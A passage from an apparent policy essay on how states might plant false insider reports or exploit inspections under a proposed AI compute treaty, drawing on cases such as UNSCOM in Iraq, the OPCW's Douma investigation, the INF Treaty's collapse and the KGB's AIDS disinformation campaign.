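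Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, had denied knowing about the antennas, but in 2002 he accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections. The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reported his view that Washington had wanted to learn how Iraq organised its security services, how strong its conventional forces were and where Saddam was hiding. He also said there had been attempts to create crises that might justify military action. Provoking a confrontation at a real inspection is similar to planting a false report, but not the same. Iraq shows that a state may exploit access it already has, but it is weaker evidence that a state would invent a violation to get access.

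The intelligence may not have been worth much. A senior American official told TIME that it "helped us only moderately", because the United States was already watching Iraq closely. Officials had an obvious reason to play it down, but the claim is plausible.

The revelations hurt the inspectors more. Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors had left just before the December air strikes, so the revelations did not end the inspections, but they did make inspections harder to restart. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, who was already facing criticism in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. That December, the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The new agency's *Basic facts* (2003) explains that UNMOVIC's staff worked for the UN, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM many of its experts. National intelligence agencies could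 give UNMOVIC information but could expect none in return, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the British inquiry into the Iraq war.

The reforms did not persuade Iraq, which dismissed UNMOVIC as UNSCOM under another name, according to Arms Control Today's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, after almost four years away.

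Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered Saddam, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. This is probably too confident. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recalls that American officials kept repeating claims about Iraqi weapons after inspectors had disproved them, so more access might not have satisfied those officials.

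### What chemical companies feared

Companies worried about foreign inspectors before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. A UN document from the treaty talks shows that by 1989 negotiators had assigned a working group to protect confidential information during checks on the chemical industry. A plant that makes pesticides or medicines may use equipment that could also make weapons, and its exact process may be worth more than the building.

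The US Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the problem. OTA's 1993 report, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, has a chapter on protecting companies' information. OTA considered some tension between verification and trade secrets unavoidable, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

When the US Senate debated ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, a speaker warned in the opening statement at one hearing that foreign competitors might abuse the treaty for industrial espionage, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The speaker opposed the treaty, calling it "dangerously flawed", and so had a reason to stress the danger. But businesses worried too. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for businesses, puts the loss of trade secrets first among American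 companies' concerns, ahead of legal liability and cost. The treaty also has an annex on protecting confidential information.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first five years, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, so the fear had little chance to come true that way. The treaty's history therefore shows how seriously companies took the threat, but not how often a rival would have acted on it.

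### What holds the accuser back

A state that forces an inspection does not conduct it itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it cannot pick the inspectors, and the accused state can exclude inspectors of certain nationalities in advance. Managed access would also limit what the inspectors see. MIRI's draft, however, would give the accuser a say in choosing the inspectors if it requested the inspection openly.

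The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accuser send an observer if the accused state agrees. Tucker describes a British exercise in which the person playing the observer had a list of secrets to collect. The hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection. He failed to get the secrets, but he could still damage the hosts' reputation, and he responded by calling a press conference and accusing them of hiding essential information.

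Neutral inspectors protect the target only if the rival can't get the information they collect. Coe and Vaynman accept that a trusted third party could in principle remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets, because it would reveal only whether the state had complied. But a rival may place its own people among the inspectors or bug their equipment, as in Iraq. Reports to governments can also leak. The experts at Tucker's workshop assumed that members of the chemical weapons treaty's council would pass on whatever they heard in council.

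Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would already visit declared sites, so a rival would gain most by forcing an inspection of a building they couldn't otherwise enter. That is also the inspection the United States or China would be most likely to block under the consensus rule.

Fear of retaliation is another deterrent. Tucker lists fear of a return inspection among the considerations that would affect a request under the chemical treaty. The United States and China both have secret computing sites, so each would have to expect the other to demand an inspection in return, perhaps by planting reports of its own. A state with few data centres would have less to lose from a return inspection.

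A rival may also have easier ways to spy. To make a planted report believable, an accuser needs real details about the site, such as its layout, staff and working hours. An intelligence service that can get them may already have a source inside or access to the company's network. An inspection would make the company more vigilant and might expose the source, so the service could learn more by keeping quiet. Forcing an inspection makes more sense for a rival that knows enough about a building to invent a plausible story but has no other way to get inside information.

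## How can a false charge discredit inspectors or excuse leaving a treaty?

An accuser may plant a false report more to weaken the treaty than to learn the target's secrets. The report can make inspectors look gullible or biased and give the accuser an excuse to stop meeting its own obligations.

Suppose the story about 1,000 undeclared chips is false. If the inspectors visit the building and find ordinary servers, the target will call them dupes, and will do so more loudly if someone reveals that a foreign intelligence service wrote the story. If the inspectors don't visit because they judge the story too weak, the accuser can pass it to a newspaper and say that the inspectorate protects the target. The accuser can complain either way, so it doesn't have to guess what the inspectors will decide.

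Declining to inspect is probably harder to defend than inspecting and finding nothing. Inspectors who find nothing can publish what they saw, but their reasons for doubting a source, such as who she is and what other governments have said about her, are often secret. MIRI's consensus rule could make this worse because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection. If either did, the public might well blame the inspectors for a refusal they had opposed.

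A state that planned to cheat could also plant a false allegation against itself. It could send inspectors a fake insider with a story that one visit would disprove, then expose the hoax to make them slower to believe a real engineer who came forward later. This scenario is hypothetical, but it would take few resources.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate, has faced a long campaign to discredit it over an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The campaign drew on real inspectors, not planted ones, but it shows how an inspectorate becomes vulnerable to such campaigns and how well it can recover.

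### The attack on Douma

On the evening of 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town about ten kilometres from Damascus. Government forces had besieged the area for five years and were trying to retake the town. A gas cylinder lay on the building's roof, and a second had apparently come through the roof of another building and was lying on a bed. The government of Bashar al-Assad and its ally Russia alleged that the violation was planted, saying that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene with Western help.

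The United States, Britain and France, three powerful members of the OPCW, bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April, before its inspectors could check the charge. The inspectors could not visit the scene until about two weeks after the alleged chemical attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. A finding that no attack had taken place would embarrass the three governments, but confirming the attack would let Russia say the inspectors had written the verdict to suit those governments.

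The OPCW published an interim report in July 2018 and a final one on 1 March 2019. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, but the investigators had no mandate to say who.

### What the two inspectors argued

In May 2019, a group of academics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published an internal OPCW paper by Ian Henderson, an inspector there. Henderson thought both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In his simulations, a falling cylinder went through the roof of the first building, but the real one had stopped there. At the second building, he could not find a way for the cylinder to pass through the hole with its valve intact and then end up on the bed.

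Brendan Whelan, a chemist, wrote most of the first draft of the interim report. In October 2019, after leaving the OPCW, he presented his objections to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents the next month. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) argues that these documents confirm that staff disagreed but disprove the claim that the OPCW doctored a draft.

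Whelan (2026) has since made the case under his own name. He says German toxicologists whom he and his colleagues consulted in June 2018 ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He adds that some chlorinated compounds at the site were no more concentrated than they would be in nature. The final report left out both points, and he believes including them would have reversed its conclusions. He says his complaint was about bias in the investigation, not about whether an attack had happened.

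Whelan also describes how hard it was to get a hearing. He wrote to the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, in March 2019 and repeatedly asked for a meeting. Arias's chief of cabinet later told two staff members that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The chief of cabinet had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria over the attack. Whelan calls this a conflict of interest, which is a reasonable concern even if he is wrong about the chemistry.

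Whelan had worked at the OPCW for more than 16 years and Henderson for about 11, and each had once been a team leader. There is no evidence that a state invented their views or induced them to speak. In a statement summarised in a United Nations (2020) document, Henderson said he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

Others then used the dissent. al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), written by a firm critic of the two men, notes that Russia sent the OPCW a letter in April 2019 making points remarkably like Henderson's, weeks before his paper became public. The similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that Russia had already seen the paper. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW formally questioned the organisation about its handling of the leak. A paper by critics,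 *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, demanded an independent re-examination of every alleged chemical attack the OPCW had investigated in Syria. A disagreement about two cylinders thus became a case against the whole institution. A hostile state would struggle to fabricate two inspectors with careers like these, but it can amplify existing dissenters.

### How the OPCW answered

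The OPCW first investigated the dissenters. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people for the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls the two men Inspectors A and B. The investigators found that Henderson had played a minor supporting role and had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' work on the cylinders. Against instructions, he had asked university professors for help and given them a USB drive of highly confidential files. Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus, because he lacked the training for fieldwork. He had agreed to the interim report in writing, and he left the organisation in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. Neither man cooperated with the inquiry. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either had given Henderson's paper to the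 website.

These findings cast doubt on how much the two men knew, but they don't show that the men were wrong. The OPCW also made a mistake that helped its critics. In late 2025 an International Labour Organization tribunal that hears staff disputes at international bodies ruled that the OPCW had censured Whelan without due process, and awarded him €20,000. As al-bab stresses, the judges did not consider what had happened in Douma, but Whelan's supporters declared him vindicated.

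The OPCW gave a better answer in January 2023, when a team with the power to assign blame reported on Douma. Members had voted 82 to 24 to create the team in June 2018, with Russia, China and Syria among those opposed. The report, OPCW (2023), draws on more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements, trials with falling cylinders and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories. It finds reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them killed 43 people, whom the investigators could name.

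The team also tested the theory that someone had staged the attack, and went through Henderson's calculations:

| Henderson's argument | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| A falling cylinder would have gone through the first roof | He assumed a drop from at least 500 metres and gave no reason. A drop from about 175 metres could explain the damage |
| The second cylinder could not have fitted through the hole | The hole was 166 cm long. The cylinder and its frame measured 167.5 cm before impact, but only about 150 cm once the fins had bent |
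| It could not have ended up on the bed | It could have hit the floor slowly, turned and bounced |

The team thought it highly unlikely that people had placed the cylinders by hand, because they would have had to carry two loads of nearly 300 kilograms up several flights of stairs, under heavy shelling, without anyone noticing. The team also consulted a toxicologist new to the case, and it concluded that chlorine killed the 43 people, which contradicts the German opinion as Whelan reports it. The evidence clearly favours the OPCW, although it handled that opinion poorly by leaving it out of the 2019 report.

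The full answer came almost five years after the Douma attack. Syria had refused the team access and, in 2021, told the OPCW that the two cylinders no longer existed. Even the first year of waiting did damage, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that has studied Douma alongside Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories. It cites an Atlantic Council count in which Assad's supporters wrote six of the ten most retweeted posts about Douma between 10 and 16 April 2018. Independent investigators at Bellingcat and The New York Times had analysed photographs and videos within months, but the OPCW took almost a year to publish its final report.

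Secrecy made the delay worse. According to al-bab, the OPCW kept its witnesses and outside experts anonymous to protect them from harm and pressure, so outsiders had to take much of its reasoning on trust. An AI inspectorate that kept its informants anonymous would also have to ask outsiders to trust much of its reasoning.

### What witnesses said after Assad fell

In December 2024, the month Assad fled to Russia, two doctors and a nurse who had treated victims in Douma said in interviews that security officers had summoned them and made them deny the attack (Abou Rahal, 2024, *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*). One doctor recalled that his interrogator had a gun on the table, pointing towards him. Officials then sent the medics, carrying recorders in their pockets, to talk to the OPCW's investigators at a Damascus hotel, and later flew them to The Hague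 to repeat the story. A man whose children died in the attack also says that the government forced him to lie, according to The World's *Survivors of Assad regime's chemical attacks are demanding justice — and support* (2025).

The medics' story is credible. Syria's new rulers have reasons to welcome it, but the OPCW had already reported in 2023, while Assad was still in power, that it had reliable indications of threats against medical staff and first responders. Their story also means that the clearest false testimony in the Douma case came from the accused government's side, through real medics from the hospital that had treated the victims. An AI inspectorate should expect a cheating state to supply engineers who testify that nothing is wrong.

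The OPCW has been able to work in Syria again, which may yet produce more evidence about Douma. By May 2026 its investigators had visited more than 20 suspected sites since March 2025, and the new authorities had given it over 50,000 pages of documents. In July 2026 Syria arrested a former colonel accused of managing chemical weapons, but AFP's *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026) links him to attacks other than the one in Douma.

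Russia's campaign against the OPCW won over few governments, according to *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), a memo from FDD, a think tank that wants tougher action against Moscow. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any state, and voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023. Later that year they voted 69 to 10 to recommend restricting exports that could help Syria make chemical weapons, but 45 states abstained, the most in any recorded OPCW vote. Some of them may have doubted the inspectors, but others probably just wanted to avoid a quarrel with Russia.

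### What a withdrawal clause requires

Discrediting the inspectors weakens a treaty from within. A state can also use an accusation to leave.

Most arms-control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give notice and describe the events, but no court or council has to agree with its reasons. The notice period is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

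An accusation of cheating gives a state that wants to leave the treaty an event to cite as its reason. It also shifts the blame, because a government that leaves after another has cheated can present itself as the injured party.

An accusation can also let a state stop complying sooner. A state that withdraws by giving notice must keep to the limits until the notice expires. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-state treaty commits a serious breach, the other can invoke it as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty. The rules for treaties with many parties are stricter, but a party can seek to suspend its own obligations if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and an AI treaty would probably qualify too.

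Six months is a long time in AI development. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100 chips would reach the draft treaty's training ceiling in about three hours. Over 180 days, they could perform about 1,500 times that much computation. A government that had already prepared the data and code could gain a great deal by persuading others that a rival's cheating had released it from the treaty immediately.

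### Russia's missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its routine inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States began to suspect that a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the treaty, it had to rely on its own intelligence.

According to CSIS, the United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States released information about it, then said that its range was legal. American officials would not publicly explain the charge in concrete terms until November 2018, more than four years after declaring the violation, because they feared exposing how they had gathered the intelligence. Russia used the delay to argue that the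 lack of proof meant it was complying.

Outsiders would have found the explanation hard to guess. The treaty allowed some tests from fixed launchers on land if the missiles were not meant for ground-based use. According to the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

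Russia's main countercharge was that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. Washington denied this, and NATO found the United States in compliance. The 9M729 charge against Russia was much better supported, and in December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach. But because much of the intelligence stayed secret, the public had little way to compare the two accusations.

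For years, then, a charge that was probably true looked much like a false one. A dishonest accuser could imitate such a charge by claiming to have a source inside the target's laboratory but to be unable to reveal more without endangering her life. Such claims are sometimes true, so other states can't automatically dismiss them.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. In December it gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

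China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the forbidden range, which gave Washington a reason to leave apart from Russian cheating. Russian officials said the Americans had simply wanted to be rid of a legal obstacle. Washington's other reason for leaving doesn't make the accusation false, but it still matters, because a government can use a true charge as an excuse just as well as a planted one.

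### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Outsiders have so far been unable to confirm or refute the charge. DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). According to GMA Network, he accused the Chinese military of muffling the 2020 explosion, a technique known as "decoupling".

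China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge at the meeting. NPR (2026) reported that the foreign ministry later called the American claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of trying to "fabricate excuses". Rodgers and Bermudez point out in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that Trump had said, four months before DiNanno's speech, that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons on an equal basis. A Chinese test would help him justify that, so Washington has a motive to publicise one, but this motive is little evidence of whether the test happened.

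The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Its head, Rob Floyd, said the network had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. DiNanno gave no exact yield, so a test may have been too small to detect, as KION noted.

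The organisation's silence on smaller explosions therefore does little to clear China. Suppose an observer thought there was a 20% chance that China had conducted a small test, and a 10% chance that the network would detect such a test. By the formula used earlier for an empty search, the lack of a detection would lower the 20% to about 18%. If China did muffle an explosion, the chance of detection would be lower still. An on-site inspection might provide more evidence, but nobody can demand one because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

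*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reported that eleven days after the speech, no other government had confirmed the charge against China, but that it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts. The public evidence does not prove the allegation or show that it was invented.

Floyd was in the awkward position that an AI inspectorate would face. If he had endorsed the charge without data, China could have called his organisation an American tool. By reporting no detection, he risked being told that its instruments were too weak. He stated what the instruments had recorded and the smallest explosion they could detect, which is probably the best defence available.

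### Whether a state needs an excuse

A government can usually leave a treaty legally without accusing anyone of breaking it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. It cited the danger of missiles from other countries and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. More recently, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the convention against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

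The need for an excuse is political, since a government may have to persuade its legislature or allies who will host its new missiles. It may also fear punishment for leaving. An AI treaty could make this fear acute, because members who shared the MIRI drafters' view of unauthorised training would probably treat a sudden withdrawal as a threat and might respond with sanctions or force. A credible report that a rival had cheated first could divide them and delay their response.

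A planted insider would be a risky excuse for leaving a treaty. A government can usually find a real ambiguity to complain about, or cite secret intelligence without producing a witness. A witness can change her story or defect, and other governments will want to question her. If they discovered that the departing state had planted her, it would lose its excuse and reveal that it had planned to leave all along.

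## Why speak through a supposed insider instead of accusing openly?

A state can falsely accuse a rival without a witness. It could make the charge in its own name, as the United States did over the alleged Chinese nuclear test. It could also send the inspectorate a private intelligence tip or leak documents to a newspaper. Using a supposed insider takes more work because someone has to play her or at least write convincingly in her voice.

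The table compares the four routes under a treaty like MIRI's draft. No one has tried any of them under an AI treaty, so the entries on evidence and blame are judgements.

| Route | Must a state put its name to the charge? | Evidence others would expect | Who takes the blame if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accusation | Yes, publicly | Enough to persuade other governments | The accuser |
| Private intelligence tip | Only to the inspectorate | Enough for analysts to check against their own data | Privately the accuser, publicly the inspectorate |
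| Supposed insider | No | A first-hand account that survives questioning | The source, then the inspectorate that believed her |
| Leak to the press | No | Enough to satisfy an editor | The newspaper, and the inspectorate if it acts on the story |

An open accuser has trouble being believed even when the charge is true. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why in a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*. To protect its spies, a government may publish its conclusions without the details that would let others check them. Because the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, other governments tend to suspect manipulation.

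A government that tips off inspectors privately avoids a public argument. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes how intelligence agencies find the first signs of cheating and international inspectors, whom more states accept as legitimate, then investigate. But the inspectors know which government sent the tip, so they can allow for its rivalries and, if the tip proves false, treat that government's next one with more suspicion. They can also check the tip against other evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, weighs governments' intelligence against declarations, its own inspections, satellite images and trade data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012).

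Under MIRI's draft, a tip might not stay private. Scher and colleagues want the inspectorate's analysts to protect the methods of the intelligence services that help them, but the inspectorate would also have to share everything with Washington and Beijing. An American tip about a Chinese data centre would therefore reach the Chinese government, presumably with the United States identified as the source. If the United States sent a supposed insider instead, Beijing would receive the story without learning who was behind it.

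A leak can hide the accusing government just as well. In November 2012, the Associated Press published a graph of nuclear-yield calculations, said to be Iranian, which it had received from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, thought the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, would neither confirm nor deny this. Hibbs warned that careless handling of such material would seriously damage the agency's credibility. Iran's ambassador was already using the episode to accuse Western countries of turning inspections into espionage, while the country behind the leak remained unnamed. However, a leak can only put pressure on people who already have the power to enter a building.

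### Honest reasons to whisper

Secrecy is weak evidence of a lie, because governments with true information often have good reason to hide its source. In 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won wide support. The CIA director later circulated an assessment that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. It kept them secret, although publishing them would have made it easier to act against Pakistan.

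Exposing a violator brings a political benefit, but it also shows the violator how to avoid being watched in future. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. An international body can ease it by keeping the evidence secret, having its own experts check it and publishing only their conclusions.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines new data on intelligence that governments gave the IAEA. When the agency got better at protecting secrets, governments shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. If governments had mainly used the channel to smear their rivals, that number would more likely have risen. The result suggests that many confidential tips were honest, though the study does not measure what share were true.

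Honest tips can still be selective. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to report their rivals and stay quiet about their friends. An AI inspectorate that dismissed every tip from a hostile government would therefore lose much of its best information.

Governments may also keep quiet about violations to protect the rules. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an international order by showing how common cheating is. An accuser that wants to wreck the treaty would therefore have a reason to go public.

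### What an insider adds

The engineer who reports the 1,000 undeclared chips seems to be speaking against her own interest, because she risks her job and perhaps prison. A rival government making the same charge risks little and may gain a lot, so people who would discount the charge from a foreign ministry may believe it from her.

A supposed insider can describe things that no satellite could photograph, such as a manager's order to keep a building off the register. She can also explain away missing evidence. If inspectors find an empty room, she can say that the chips were moved out on Tuesday night.

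MIRI's draft treaty would make a supposed insider hard to challenge, because an accused state that revealed her identity or arrested her as a foreign agent might itself be violating the treaty. The treaty wouldn't protect her if she were lying, but the accused state might be unable to prove that she was. Calling her a spy wouldn't help much either, since a guilty government would say the same about a real engineer.

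The United States and China would see the supposed insider's report, so they could look for mistakes in it, such as a loading dock that the building doesn't have. The sharing rule endangers real engineers, but it would also help an innocent superpower expose an impostor. A smaller country has no right to see the report, so it couldn't check it this way.

If the story collapses, the state behind it can say that the supposed insider acted alone, and it keeps its reputation with the inspectorate. Analysts can also consult the record of a government that sends tips every year, but they have no record to consult for an invented engineer who speaks only once.

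Even if inspectors proved that a government had sent the supposed engineer, the chips she described could still exist. An intelligence service that learned of a real violation by tapping a cable might have her report it to avoid revealing the tap. Her allegation would then be true even though her biography was false, so inspectors would have to check the building as well as the source.

### The missing signature

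Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection starts with a request from a member state. That government has to risk its reputation on the charge, because the other members will know who made the request if it turns out to be abusive.

MIRI's draft also has this route, but an accuser could avoid it by getting the engineer's story to the analysts, since the Executive Council could act on their work alone. An accuser on the Council would still have to vote, but voting to follow up the analysts' findings commits a government to much less than making the charge itself. Penalties that applied only to requesting states would not affect an accuser that went through the analysts.

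The state that requests an inspection has a say in choosing the inspectors, which a hidden accuser could hardly claim. A state may therefore prefer to accuse openly if it wants a friendly inspector on site, but it can stay hidden if it wants to disrupt the target or embarrass the inspectorate.

Still, there is a good case for accepting reports that no government has signed. If every inspection needed a government's signature, some true reports would never be investigated, because a real engineer may not find a government willing to take up her story. Small states may fear American or Chinese retaliation, and larger ones may want to protect a trade deal or an ally.

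### An American scientist in an Indian newspaper

The Soviet Union used a supposed American scientist in a campaign to blame the United States for AIDS. In July 1983, *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, published a letter headlined "AIDS may invade India", which it attributed to an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" in New York. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had reputedly founded *Patriot* in 1962 as an outlet for disinformation, according to Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared*.

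The letter-writer claimed that experts at Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory in Maryland, had developed the AIDS virus as a weapon. The writer said that American scientists had collected unknown viruses in Africa and Latin America to make it, might have tested it on Haitians, drug users and gay men, and planned to test it next in Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival. If true, this would have been a grave breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors to investigate it. In fact, HIV descends from viruses of African apes and monkeys.

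The letter was about 80% fact and 20% forgery, according to the scholar Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). The writer recounted the real history of American biological weapons research before adding the false claim. The writer said only that it was "fairly safe to conclude" that Fort Detrick had made the virus, and did not claim to have worked on it or seen it made. Posing as a scientist made the accusation look independent and expert, but the letter offered no direct knowledge. This was enough for a newspaper to print it, though an inspector would have needed more evidence.

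The letter had little visible effect for two years. In September 1985, the KGB told Bulgaria's security service that it was running a campaign to blame AIDS on secret American weapons experiments. The KGB cited "facts" that had already appeared in the Indian press, according to the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*. In October, the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* reported on the *Patriot* letter. Moscow could now present the accusation as something an American had written in an Indian newspaper.

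People with no known link to the KGB helped spread the story. John Seale, a British specialist in venereal disease, had assumed that the virus was natural. He wrote that the Soviet articles led him to seriously consider whether it was man-made, and he decided that this was quite likely. On 26 December 1985, Moscow Radio cited him as support for the Soviet charge, though Seale later said his conclusions didn't show that any particular laboratory was responsible. An inspectorate could similarly count two reports as independent when one had inspired the other.

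Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany, made the theory seem scientific. In 1986, a brochure containing his work circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe, and newspapers in Africa and India picked it up. The next year, the American news presenter Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on CBS without asking the US government for a response, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. The East German security service, the Stasi, took some of the credit for Segal's success, but Geissler and Sprinkle found that the Stasi had not directed him and had trouble keeping track of him. They couldn't rule out that the KGB had influenced him, but found no evidence that it had.

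### How the Soviet role came out

Reporters who looked for the original letter in 1986 could not find it. *Patriot*'s editor told one reporter that checking the files would take about ten days, and never gave him a copy. A British newspaper concluded that *Patriot* had never printed the letter. The US embassy in New Delhi did obtain a copy, and a US government working group publicised this and other Soviet disinformation. The historian Douglas Selvage told The MIT Press Reader that such exposure caused an international backlash and pressured Moscow to limit its campaigns.

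Russia's intelligence service revealed the KGB's role in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the fact-checking site Myth Detector, Yevgeny Primakov, then the service's chief, confirmed it. The best documents turned up later in Sofia, where the Bulgarians had kept the telegrams their allies sent them. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch had lost or destroyed about 90% of its own files.

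Even these documents don't show who wrote the 1983 letter. The KGB's foreign intelligence archive remains closed, and the earliest conclusive evidence of the campaign is the telegram of September 1985. Selvage thinks the KGB most likely began in 1983, which fits *Patriot*'s history and the later use of the letter. Russia admitted responsibility nine years after the letter, but the story continued to circulate. In February 2018, the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was still citing Segal's theory, according to the Wilson Center.

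### What can go wrong for the sponsor

Nobody could question the anonymous scientist in *Patriot*, but inspectors would want to question an engineer who alleged a treaty violation. They could ask her to sketch the building, name her manager or explain how she got past the security desk. Her sponsor would have to prepare her with real details, and one wrong answer might ruin the story. An anonymous written report avoids the interview but carries less weight. Inspectors also need to question the source themselves. American intelligence relied on Curveball, an Iraqi defector who had invented his story, while German intelligence controlled access to him.

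An insider can change sides too. The asylum in MIRI's draft might put her and her family beyond the sponsor's reach. She could then reveal who recruited her, perhaps in return for money or immunity. Assad's officers forced Syrian medics to deny the Douma attack, and the medics changed their account after he fled.

A sponsor could avoid some of these dangers by deceiving a real employee with forged documents. She couldn't reveal the sponsor's role because she wouldn't know about it, and she would know the building well enough to pass the interview. But inspectors could examine the documents for signs of forgery, and she might check for herself and find that the chips weren't there.

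The more people who know about a planted report, the more likely it is that someone will trace it. Suppose ten people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing the secret each year. The chance that it survives one year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Over nine years it is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. If fifty people know, the chance falls to about 61% over one year and 1% over nine. The KGB made exposure more likely by bringing in allied services, each with its own staff and files.

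How long the accuser must hide its role behind the supposed insider depends on what it wants. A few weeks may be enough to force one disruptive inspection, but if it used the insider's report to justify leaving the treaty, it would have to stay hidden for years.

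## What happened when states took false weapons charges to international bodies?

Some governments make false charges in their own names. When the KGB blamed the United States for AIDS, it attributed the claim to a supposed American scientist, but three decades earlier the Soviet Union, China and North Korea had openly accused the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea. In 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, and accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. All three open charges reached international bodies, but those bodies had very different powers to check them.

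| | Germ warfare in Korea | Laboratories in Ukraine | Dirty bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | American aircraft dropped infected insects | Ukraine and the United States ran a military biological programme | Ukraine planned a radioactive explosion on its own soil |
| Evidence offered | Insects, microscope slides, airmen's confessions | Documents, a patent, a drone, lists of germs | Claims about three named sites |
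| Who could investigate | The Red Cross or a UN team, if the accusers let them in | The Security Council, if nine members agreed | Nuclear inspectors, at Ukraine's invitation |
| How it ended | The accusers refused every independent inquiry | The Council declined to open an inquiry | Inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity |
| What the accuser gained | Mass protests and a story that still circulates | Months of attention at UN meetings | Brief attention |

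### Germ warfare in Korea

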